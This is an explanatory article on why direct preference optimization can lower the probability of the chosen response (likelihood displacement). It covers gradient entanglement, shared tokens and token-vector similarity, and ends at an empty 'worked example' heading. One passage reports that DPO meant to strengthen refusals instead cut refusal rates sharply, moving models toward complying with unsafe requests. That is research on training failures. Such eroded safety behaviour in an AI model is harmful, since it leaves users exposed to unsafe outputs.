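# How similarity between chosen and rejected responses drives likelihood displacement in direct preference optimization

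## How preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, a chosen response that a human or AI rater preferred, and a rejected response. The aim is a model that favors the chosen kind of answer over the rejected kind. In many training runs, however, the probability of the chosen response falls while the training objective improves. One proposed cause is that the two responses in a pair are too similar.

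Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shortcut to replace the established procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, the number that training tries to reduce, computed directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It is simple and takes little compute, and developers of open models quickly adopted it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

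### How a model gives a response a probability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation.

The same calculation gives a probability to a response that someone else has written. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01. These products become tiny for longer texts, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 ≈ −4.61. This sum is the response's log-probability. It is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means a likelier response. A drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.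 A response of ordinary length often has a log-probability in the negative hundreds because it has many tokens.

The model turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token unembedding. To score a token, the model takes the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then converts all the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

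Suppose a toy model has two-number vectors and a three-word vocabulary. After some prompt, the hidden embedding is (2, 1), and the unembeddings are (1, 1) for "No", (1, 0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The scores are then 3, 2.5 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. "No" and "Never" score well because their unembeddings point in much the same direction as the hidden embedding.

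A token's unembedding is the same wherever the token appears, but the hidden embedding changes with each token the model processes. The hidden embeddings of two responses to the same prompt can therefore differ only after the first token where the responses differ. Training can change both kinds of vector.

### What the loss rewards

The DPO loss uses four log-probabilities per pair. Two come from the model in training, one for each response. The other two come from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from just before DPO began. Call the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's the margin, and write M for the margin under the model in training and M₀ for the margin under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

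loss = −log σ( β (M − M₀) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. Rafailov and colleagues' own formula groups the same four numbers differently. It takes, for each response, the logarithm of its probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference, and multiplies by β. That quantity is the response's implicit reward, and the loss depends on the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

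The loss falls when the model separates the two responses more widely than the reference model did. The constant β comes from the RLHF objective, where it sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference, while a small one lets it move further away. A pair influences training most when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the chosen one, and its influence shrinks as the margin in favor of the chosen response grows.

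The chosen response's log-probability does not appear on its own in the formula. For example, a pair's chosen response might start at a log-probability of −10 and its rejected response at −12, with the starting model as reference and β set to 0.1. The table shows three possible results of training on this pair.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.693 |
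| Both fall | −14 | −20 | 6 | 0.513 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −8 | −14 | 6 | 0.513 |
| Both rise | −5 | −11 | 6 | 0.513 |

All three endings have the same loss. In the first, the chosen response has become about 55 times less likely, falling from roughly one chance in 22,000 to one in 1.2 million, while the rejected response has become about 3,000 times less likely. The loss depends only on how much the gap between their log-probabilities has widened.

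Each training update combines a push to raise the likelihood of the preferred response with a push to lower that of the dispreferred one. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so their net effect can be to lower the preferred response's likelihood or raise the dispreferred one's, even though Rafailov and colleagues described the update as increasing the first and decreasing the second.

Real runs often look like the "both fall" row. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Between the first pass over the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones, so the margin grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far more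 than anyone would use in practice, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen to −280.5 by the hundredth.

The chosen response's probability also falls in shorter training on a larger model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over a dataset of Reddit posts with paired summaries. Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% had a probability that kept falling in every later pass. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take images as well as text, where the chosen response's implicit reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined steadily.

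Preference training does not always lower the probability of the preferred answer. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots runs on Reddit summaries in which the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell together. Some runs ended with both higher than before and some with both lower, and the margin between them grew in either case.

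### Likelihood displacement, benign and catastrophic

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named and defined likelihood displacement. Under their definition, displacement occurs for a single preference pair if training reduces the loss but also lowers the chosen response's log-probability. It occurs for a dataset if training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

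A dataset can show displacement on average even when most of its chosen responses gain probability, if the rest lose enough. Long responses weigh heavily in this average because their log-probabilities can change more.

Probabilities over all possible responses sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose in total goes to other responses. The training loss does not determine which ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can make the same progress on the preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

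Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when probability shifts to responses as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when it shifts to substantially worse ones. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer "No" over "Never" as a one-word answer. Some probability went to "No" with a leading space, which is harmless, but the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply as well.

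Catastrophic displacement also occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had generated the responses themselves, and for more than 70% of the prompts both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability toward compliance. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so the drop was not the usual trade-off of safety for helpfulness.

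It is less clear how often displacement does harm outside such cases. DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in that setting. For Yuan and colleagues, the danger arises when the model should produce the chosen response, such as a correct mathematical solution or an answer written by a stronger model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods, while Lambert wrote that its exact practical impact "is not well known".

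In an experiment by Pipano and colleagues, judges preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass through the training data, but only 34.7% of the time after four. With a modified loss that reduced displacement, the rate stayed at about 51%. This suggests that displacement contributed to the decline, but the new loss also changed how strongly training kept the model close to its reference, which could also explain the difference.

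### Similarity as a proposed cause

Some explanations of the fall don't depend on how similar the responses are. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) attributed it to the common practice of first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. The average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model starts at zero and, algebraically, must become negative once the trained model differs from the reference. Because a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses produces similar text, the chosen responses should also lose probability on average. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning step, the chosen responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero. This cannot fully explain the fall, however, because Razin and colleagues also found large falls in models that had not gone through that step.

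Pipano and colleagues attributed the drop to the penalty for departing from the reference model. They showed that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. Any optimal solution to that version gives each of those responses, chosen or rejected, at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some response outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward. The result describes where training could end but not how it gets there.

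Both accounts may be right as far as they go. Neither gives a reason why one pair should fall further than another because its responses resemble each other, and that is what the similarity hypothesis predicts. Testing the prediction requires a measure of similarity, and the word can mean at least seven things:

- The two responses share many tokens.
- Their edit distance is small, meaning that few insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens turn one into the other. Pal and colleagues (2024) linked this measure to the fall.
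- They mean the same thing.
- The tokens in which they differ have close unembeddings, so that any hidden embedding gives those tokens similar scores.
- Their hidden embeddings are close. One can compare only the final ones or add them up over the whole response, as Razin and colleagues do in their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score.
- The model gives them close probabilities before training.
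- They are close in quality, so that a rater would find it hard to choose.

A single pair can be similar in one of these senses and not in another. To study which words a DPO model penalizes, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and made a false copy. They changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management, and kept every other word the same.

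The two summaries are nearly identical in shared tokens and edit distance, but they differ greatly in meaning, at least for anyone deciding whether to negotiate, and in quality, since one of them is false. Their hidden embeddings are equal up to the word "offered" and can diverge after it. The similarity between the two salary figures' unembeddings and the gap between their probabilities both depend on the model, though a model that uses the post well should assign the false figure a much lower probability.

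"No" and "Never" show the opposite pattern. They mean almost the same thing, but as one-token answers they share no tokens, so their edit distance is the largest possible for two such answers.

Finding risky training pairs would require different methods for the two kinds of similarity. If shared wording lowers the chosen response's probability, then a worked solution paired with a copy containing one wrong digit is risky, and a simple text comparison would find it. If closeness in the model's internal vectors is responsible, a developer has to run the model to find the risky pairs, and a pair that is risky for one model may be safe for another. Developers therefore need to know whether similarity causes the chosen response to lose probability and, if so, which kind of similarity does.

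## Why shared wording ties the two responses together

In early 2024, before likelihood displacement had a name, Pal and colleagues proposed that a small edit distance between the two responses makes the chosen one lose probability, according to Razin and colleagues' survey of earlier explanations. Yuan and colleagues later used Pal and colleagues' assumptions in a more detailed analysis of pairs that differ in a single token.

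Tajwar, Singh and colleagues arrived at a similar idea by comparing two training runs in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). When they trained Pythia-1.4B on the AlpacaFarm preference data, both responses lost probability. When they trained the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of different ability, so a GPT-4 answer may be paired with a GPT-3.5 answer. The researchers believed that the responses in such pairs differed more in meaning, which let a large enough model raise the chosen response's probability while lowering the rejected one's.

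The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because the model, its earlier training and the dataset all changed at once. Tajwar and colleagues allowed for this, concluding that the chosen response can gain probability when the rejected one is "sufficiently different", the model has enough capacity and the reference model is suitable. They also ran a toy simulation with ten-token responses and a loss closely related to DPO. The chosen responses gained probability with few prompts and lost it with many. The same process generated the pairs in both cases, so the number of pairs can matter even when the similarity within each pair stays the same.

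These early claims did not explain how lowering the likelihood of one response could also lower that of another. Yuan and colleagues explained this by following a single training step.

### One training step

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter rises. Write c for the chosen response's gradient and r for the rejected response's. On a single pair, one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters by

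k (c − r)

where k is a positive number that combines the step size, β and the pair's current influence on training. Moving along c raises the chosen response's log-probability, and moving against r lowers the rejected response's.

For a small step, the change in any log-probability is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the movement of the parameters. The two changes are therefore

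change in chosen ≈ k ( ‖c‖² − c·r )

change in rejected ≈ k ( c·r − ‖r‖² )

Let c and r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Their inner product, c·r, measures how much raising one log-probability also raises the other. If training only raised the chosen response's log-probability, it would increase by k‖c‖². Lowering the rejected response's log-probability at the same time subtracts k(c·r) from that gain. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

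The table works through three examples with k set to 1.

| ‖c‖² | ‖r‖² | c·r | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

In the first row, the inner product is smaller than both squared norms, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. In the second, it exceeds only the chosen response's squared norm, and both responses become less likely. In the third, it exceeds only the rejected response's squared norm, and both become more likely. A step cannot make the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely, because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds both of their squared norms. The margin changes by k‖c − r‖², which cannot be negative, so the loss improves in every row.

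Similar gradients lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected gradient is also longer than the chosen one. In the second row, the chosen gradient has length 2 and the rejected gradient has length 3, so the chosen response's probability falls only if the cosine between them is above 2/3. If the two gradients had the same length, their inner product could not exceed the chosen gradient's squared norm, and the probability could not fall however closely the gradients aligned.

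A few months earlier, Tajwar and colleagues had proved that if the gradient inner product is zero or negative on average, also training against the rejected responses leaves the chosen ones at least as likely as training on the chosen ones alone would. This is consistent with the formula for the chosen response, where subtracting a negative inner product adds to the gain. By the same formula, their condition is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, because the inner product can be positive as long as it stays below ‖c‖².

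### What shared tokens add

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The inner product c·r is therefore the sum of the inner products between each token's gradient in the chosen response and each token's gradient in the rejected one. If both responses begin with the same words, each opening token has exactly the same gradient in both. After the responses diverge, a token they share follows slightly different text in each, but its two gradients may still point in nearly the same direction. Shared wording can therefore raise the inner product.

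*InfoPO* (2025) attributes the rejected response's larger gradient to the course of training. As that response becomes very unlikely, its gradient grows extremely large, while the chosen response's gradient shrinks. Shared wording does not by itself enlarge the rejected gradient, but because the two responses share tokens, the large push against the rejected response also makes the chosen one less likely.

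This account exaggerates how much the rejected gradient can grow. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores that the model feeds into the softmax function has a squared norm of at most 2, however unlikely the token becomes. The squared norm shrinks toward zero as the token's probability approaches 1, and is at most 0.005 at a probability of 0.95. At the level of the scores, a large imbalance therefore comes mainly from tokens that the model already predicts confidently in the chosen response and less confidently in the rejected one. This imbalance can exist at the start of training, before the rejected response has become unlikely.

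### A pair that differs in one token

Suppose the chosen response is "The train leaves at noon from platform four", the rejected response has "midnight" in place of "noon", and each word is one token. Yuan and colleagues divide such a pair into the tokens before the difference, the differing token and the tokens after it. They simplify the model by letting training adjust the scores at each position directly, without going through the rest of the network.

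Up to the first token where they differ, both responses have the same tokens in the same context. The gradients for these tokens are equal and cancel in c − r, so "The train leaves at" keeps its probability.

At the difference, raising a token's own score by a small amount raises its log-probability by that amount times one minus its probability. Raising a competing token's score lowers it by that amount times the competitor's probability. Let p be the probability of "noon" at this position and q the probability of "midnight". The training step raises the score for "noon" by k and lowers the score for "midnight" by k. The first movement adds k(1 − p) to the log-probability of "noon" and the second adds kq, for a total of

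k ( 1 − p + q )

This is never negative, so the differing token gains. With p = 0.4, q = 0.3, and k = 1 as before, the gain is 0.9.

The main text of Yuan and colleagues' paper misprints the formula as 1 + p − q, but their appendix has the correct version, 1 − p + q. Both versions predict a gain, but its size differs when the model already strongly prefers the right word. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, the correct gain is 0.15, while the misprinted formula gives 1.85. A confident model thus gains little at the differing token, and small losses elsewhere can outweigh that gain.

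After the word that differs, both responses continue with "from platform four", but the model predicts these words from different contexts. Suppose that at one of these positions only two tokens are possible, and that the model gives the shared one a probability of 0.85 after "noon" and 0.70 after "midnight". The analysis treats the scores in the two contexts as the same adjustable numbers. Raising the chosen response's probability moves the shared token's score up by 0.15, because the token's probability there is 0.15 short of 1. Lowering the rejected response's probability moves the same score down by 0.30. The shared token's score therefore changes by −0.15 and, by the same reasoning, its competitor's changes by +0.15. Each change lowers the shared token's log-probability in the chosen response by 0.15 × 0.15, for a total drop of 0.045.

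The loss arises because the model is less sure of the ending after "midnight", which makes the rejected gradient at this position twice as long as the chosen one. The two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

The contributions add up along the response. For the table, we assume that a third word has the remaining 0.3 probability at the differing position, and that every later position has the numbers just given.

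| Part of the response | Share of ‖c‖² | Share of c·r | Change in chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing token | 0.54 | −0.36 | +0.90 |
| One later token | 0.045 | 0.09 | −0.045 |
| Twenty later tokens | 0.90 | 1.80 | −0.90 |
| Differing token and twenty later tokens | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 |

Twenty later tokens exactly cancel the gain, and a twenty-first would make the whole chosen response less likely, even though training has made the correct word more likely. A shared opening would add equal amounts to ‖c‖² and c·r, so it would not change the result.

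However, a long ending alone is not enough to cancel the gain. If the model gave every later token a probability of 0.99 after the chosen word and 0.98 after the rejected one, each token would lose only 0.0002, so it would take 4,500 of them to cancel a gain of 0.9. The losses matter most when the model's predictions for the ending are uncertain and depend substantially on the differing word.

### Where the argument can fail

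The result depends on the two contexts sharing parameters. If training could adjust the scores after "noon" and after "midnight" separately, lowering the rejected ending would not affect the chosen one, and each later token in the chosen response would gain 0.045. A real model falls between full sharing and full separation because it uses the same parameters in both contexts but computes a different hidden embedding in each, so the effect of shared wording depends partly on those embeddings. In the example, the chosen ending loses probability only if more than half of the full-sharing inner product remains. If training changed only the token unembeddings and the two hidden embeddings had length 1, the fraction remaining would equal the inner product of those embeddings.

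The result also relies on an assumption that Yuan and colleagues took from Pal and colleagues. At every later position, the model must give the shared token at least as much probability in the chosen context as in the rejected one, and must not give any other token more probability in the chosen context than in the rejected one. If the two probabilities in the example were reversed, to 0.70 after the chosen word and 0.85 after the rejected one, the loss of 0.045 would become a gain of 0.09, and every part of the response after the opening would become more likely.

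The shared ending may be likelier after the chosen word or after the rejected one, depending on how the pair was made. If someone started with a good answer and changed one word to create the rejected response, the ending was written to follow the chosen word and probably fits it better. If they started with a model's faulty answer and corrected one word, the model wrote the ending after the faulty word and may assign it a higher probability there. Both methods produce pairs with an edit distance of one, yet the analysis can predict that the likelihood of the chosen response's ending will fall for the first and rise for the second.

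When the chosen and rejected responses differ only in their last token, there are no later tokens to lose probability. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response's last token then gains probability, assuming that only the unembeddings are trained and that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of possible tokens. They add that the probability of the whole response might still fall, because the probabilities of its earlier tokens depend on the same parameters.

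The shared opening's gradient is the same in both responses, so it cancels in c − r, but the opening's log-probability can still fall because the step changes parameters that the opening uses. The change is k times the inner product of the opening's gradient with c − r, which can be positive or negative. The simplified analysis gives zero only because it assigns each position its own scores. In a full model, a long opening has a large gradient, so even a slightly negative alignment with c − r can lower its log-probability by more than the differing token gains. Yuan and colleagues note in an appendix that a long shared opening can also violate the gradient condition by pushing c·r above ‖c‖².

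More similarity does not always mean more displacement. If the two responses are identical, their gradients are equal, so c − r is zero and the pair has no effect on the model. As the gradients of two responses become more alike, the fall in the chosen response's likelihood from a single step must eventually shrink to zero.

The fall can still become larger relative to the growth in margin. Take a chosen gradient of (2, 0) and a rejected gradient of (2.1, 0). With k set to 1, a step changes the chosen response's log-probability by −0.2 and the rejected one's by −0.21, so the margin grows by only 0.01. The chosen response loses 20 units of log-probability for each unit of margin, compared with a third of a unit in the earlier example. Because the margin hardly moves, the pair also keeps most of its influence on later steps. A near-identical pair could therefore lower the chosen response's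 log-probability only slightly in one step but substantially over a long run. This depends on the gradients keeping roughly the same relation throughout, which the one-step formulas cannot guarantee. It also requires the small difference between the gradients to lie along the chosen gradient, because a perpendicular difference would leave the chosen response's log-probability unchanged.

### The sentiment experiment

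Yuan and colleagues tested their predictions by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages such as "Happy mothers day mom xoxo." The chosen response named the correct sentiment and the rejected response named the wrong one. The wording around the label varied between runs.

| Format | Response, with the rejected label in brackets | Chosen log-probability | Cosine between the two gradients |
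|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | positive [negative] | Rose | Soon fell below zero and stayed there |
| Short suffix | It has a positive [negative] sentiment. | Fell | Positive |
| Long suffix | It has a positive [negative] sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further | Positive and higher |

The order of the results matches the analysis. Comparing the short and long endings is the most informative, because those responses differ only in the number of shared tokens after the label. The single-token answer lacks both the opening "It has a" and the ending, so its better result could come from the absence of either.

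For one example with the long ending, the researchers also compared the gradients of individual tokens. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product. The similarity was much higher for tokens that appeared in both responses, in some cases close to 1. The researchers concluded that the shared words produce entanglement and the words that differ reduce it.

The experiment supports the link between shared wording and gradient similarity better than it supports the full explanation of why the chosen response loses probability. In the preprint, which tested four formats, Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the short- and long-suffix runs did not violate the gradient condition. The chosen response lost probability in those runs even though the inner product, while positive, was too small for the one-step formula to predict a fall. At a cosine of 0.4, for example, the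 formula predicts a fall only when the rejected gradient is more than 2.5 times as long as the chosen one.

The assumption about the ending is also doubtful in this task. It requires the model to assign a higher probability to "sentiment based on my judgement" after the correct label than after the wrong one. The correct label is "positive" for a happy message and "negative" for an unhappy one, and nothing in the ending's wording favors whichever label is correct. The model's probabilities might still differ in this way, because they also depend on the message.

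Interference between pairs could explain the mismatch. The formula describes one small step on one pair, but training takes many steps on many pairs. In the sentiment data, the same sentence is the chosen response to a happy message and the rejected response to an unhappy one. Lowering its probability for the unhappy message could also lower it for the happy one, especially before the model has learned to tell the messages apart. This explanation fits the design of the task, but the reported experiments do not test it separately.

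*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence that training pairs interfere with one another. GPT-4o wrote a preferred and a dispreferred response to the same prompt. One gradient step on that pair alone raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the other, with almost no effect on unrelated responses. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. In training on many pairs, the gradient from one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper proposes as a possible reason that chosen responses become less likely. The single-pair result does not rule out the chosen response becoming less likely when the two responses are nearly identical, since the pair tested was written to contrast. But the experiment suggests that studying each pair in isolation can miss part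 of the cause.

### Common words in ordinary pairs

In most preference datasets, the paired responses differ by more than one word, but even responses written separately share many frequent tokens. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of all tokens in the responses and 85.9% of the overlap between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. In a set of UltraFeedback pairs, 50 to 53 frequent tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer, made up roughly half of the overlap. Most were words such as "the" and "and", punctuation marks and formatting symbols.

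Saini and colleagues then calculated the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at several points during a DPO run, once with all tokens and once without the frequent tokens' terms. Both calculations used the same model parameters and full response text. Leaving out these terms lowered the average cosine at every point. This extends Yuan and colleagues' finding from artificial sentences to ordinary responses, and it led Saini's group to try a version of DPO that ignores the frequent tokens when scoring a response.

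The measurement covers only part of the gradient condition. If the gradients' lengths stay the same, a lower cosine between them makes the chosen response's probability less likely to fall, but leaving out tokens also changes the lengths. Saini and colleagues present the result as a diagnostic and do not claim that removing frequent tokens eliminates entanglement in general.

Their overlap count also ignores position. A comma in the second sentence of one response can match a comma in the fifth sentence of the other, although the model predicts the two from different contexts. Such a match need not produce the nearly equal gradients that a shared token produces in a near-identical pair. Overlap in common words may therefore be a poor predictor of which pairs will lose the most probability. Edit distance accounts for token order, but it failed to predict the fall in probability when Razin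 and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback.

One-word answers are harder to explain by shared wording. Two different one-token answers have no tokens in common, and Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen one should gain probability. Their proof keeps the hidden embedding h fixed, trains only the unembeddings, and assumes that the model starts with equal probability on each of M possible tokens. The inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients is then −‖h‖²/M, and each gradient has squared norm ‖h‖²(M − 1)/M. The chosen token's log-probability therefore rises by k‖h‖², whatever the value of M. For any starting probabilities p of the chosen token and q of the rejected one, the change is k‖h‖²(1 − p + q), which is never negative.

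Razin and colleagues nevertheless found that "No" lost probability when they trained models to prefer it over "Never". Their training could change the hidden embedding as well as the unembeddings, so training the model against "Never" could also change the embedding it uses to predict "No".

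## One-word answers: similarity between token vectors

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the likelihood of "No" fell when it was paired with "Never". They trained on a single prompt at a time, so interference from other pairs cannot explain the result, and neither can shared wording.

### The single-prompt experiment

Razin and colleagues took their prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must accept or reject as something it would say. They used 1,000 statements about whether the ends justify the means. They first fine-tuned each model on one-word replies for one pass through the data. Each reply was chosen at random from words such as "No", "Never" and "Maybe" if the statement endorsed the idea, and from words such as "Yes", "Sure" and "Certainly" if it did not. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of replies, for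 example "No" preferred over "Never".

They repeated each setting on ten randomly chosen prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so that unstable training could not explain the result. At least five runs in every setting met this condition. The table shows the average fall in the chosen token's probability, including results for two variants, one that skipped the initial fine-tuning and one that replaced DPO with IPO, a related method whose loss targets a fixed margin.

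| Model | Pair | DPO | DPO without fine-tuning | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
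| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

The chosen token lost probability in every setting, though some of the losses under IPO were tiny. Its probability can therefore fall without shared text, a large dataset, or prior fine-tuning.

### What the falls measure

The arrows do not run from the start of training to the end. Each marks the largest drop between any two steps, and the first of those steps may come after a steep rise. An appendix to the paper lists the three tokens that had gained most by steps 5, 25 and 100, which gives a partial record of where the chosen token stood relative to its starting probability. These are the figures for the main DPO runs:

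| Model and pair | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Yes over No | +0.87 | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B, No over Never | +0.27 (4 of 8 runs) | not in top three | +0.02 (1 of 8 runs) |
| Gemma-2B, Yes over No | +0.88 | +0.93 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B, No over Never | +0.82 | +0.86 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, Yes over No | +0.53 | +0.24 (7 of 10 runs) | not in top three |
| Llama-3-8B, Sure over Yes | +0.79 (4 of 5 runs) | +0.85 | +0.86 |

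In four of the six settings, the chosen token's probability ended well above its starting value. OLMo's "Yes" must have started near 0.09, climbed to about 0.96 and dropped back to 0.27. Llama's "Sure" fell to 0.39 at some point but had recovered by the end. In the variant without fine-tuning, the probability of "Sure" rose almost to 1, then shifted almost entirely to " certain" (with a leading space) by step 25 and returned to "Sure" by step 100.

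In 14 of the 18 settings, the chosen token's probability was higher, on average, at the end of training than at the start. The lists of top gainers don't show whether this was true in the other four. Likelihood displacement is defined by comparing the model before and after training, so most of these settings show none over the full 100 steps. They do show it over part of the run, because the chosen token's probability fell while the loss kept improving. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a similar pattern, in which the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines.

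The same lists show when probability went to words of opposite meaning. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained an average of 0.40 across all eight runs by step 5. "No" had also gained in half of those runs, so some of the probability must have come from other tokens. By step 25, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three, and " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. The IPO runs changed in the same way but more slowly, with "Yes" up by 0.50 at step 25 and " no" up by 0.94 at step 100. When Llama was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the words "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each appeared among the top gainers at step 5 in only one run of five.

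The shift toward the opposite answer was mostly brief, but it could still matter in ordinary training, which uses each pair only once or a few times and might stop during the early phase.

The drops in the chosen answer's probability are poor evidence that similarity determines the size of the effect. "Yes" and "No" are opposites, while "No" and "Never", or "Sure" and "Yes", are near-synonyms. The opposite pair had the larger drop in four of the nine comparisons between the two kinds of pair within the same model and method. Under the main DPO setup, Llama's probability of "Yes" fell by 0.96 when "No" was the rejected answer, while its probability of "Sure" fell by only 0.59 when "Yes" was the rejected answer.

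This is not a clean test for or against an effect of similarity, because the two pairs for each model differ in their chosen token and prompts as well as in how close their meanings are. Opposites such as "Yes" and "No" may also have similar unembeddings, since they answer the same questions. The pairs differ more clearly in which tokens gained probability. After fine-tuning to prefer "Yes" over "No", the tokens with notable gains were other spellings of "yes", whereas for the near-synonyms they included words that meant the opposite of the chosen one.

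### Two routes to a token's score

Razin and colleagues explain the falls with a theorem about a single pair of one-token answers. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding, so training can change the score by changing either vector. The theorem assumes that training can adjust both vectors directly. In a real model, a network computes the hidden embedding, so training can change it only through the network's parameters.

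Write u for the chosen token's unembedding, v for the rejected token's, and h for the hidden embedding after the prompt. Let p and q be the two tokens' probabilities. One small training step then does two things:

- It adds kh to u and subtracts kh from v, where k is the same positive factor as before. The chosen token's score rises by k‖h‖² and the rejected token's falls by the same amount. No other score changes.
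- It adds k(u − v) to h. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, because they all use the same h. A token with unembedding w gains k times w·(u − v).

A token's log-probability changes by the change in its own score minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A token can therefore gain score and still lose probability if likelier or better-aligned tokens gain more. Applying this rule to both movements gives the theorem:

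change in chosen ≈ k [ (1 − p)‖u‖² + q‖v‖² + (1 − p + q)‖h‖² − (1 − p + q) u·v − Σ π(z) w(z)·(u − v) ]

The sum runs over every token z other than the chosen and rejected ones, with π(z) as its probability and w(z) as its unembedding.

The first three terms are never negative, and they raise the chosen token's probability. The fourth, the similarity term, lowers it when the two unembeddings point in similar directions, making u·v large and positive. The last term lowers it when likely competing tokens have unembeddings that align with u − v, the direction in which training on the pair moves the hidden embedding.

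Razin and colleagues prove that, among the other tokens, those whose vectors best align with u − v gain the most log-probability. If "No" and "Never" share a component of refusal, subtracting one vector from the other removes much of it. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusing, and "Yes" may happen to align with it.

### A worked example

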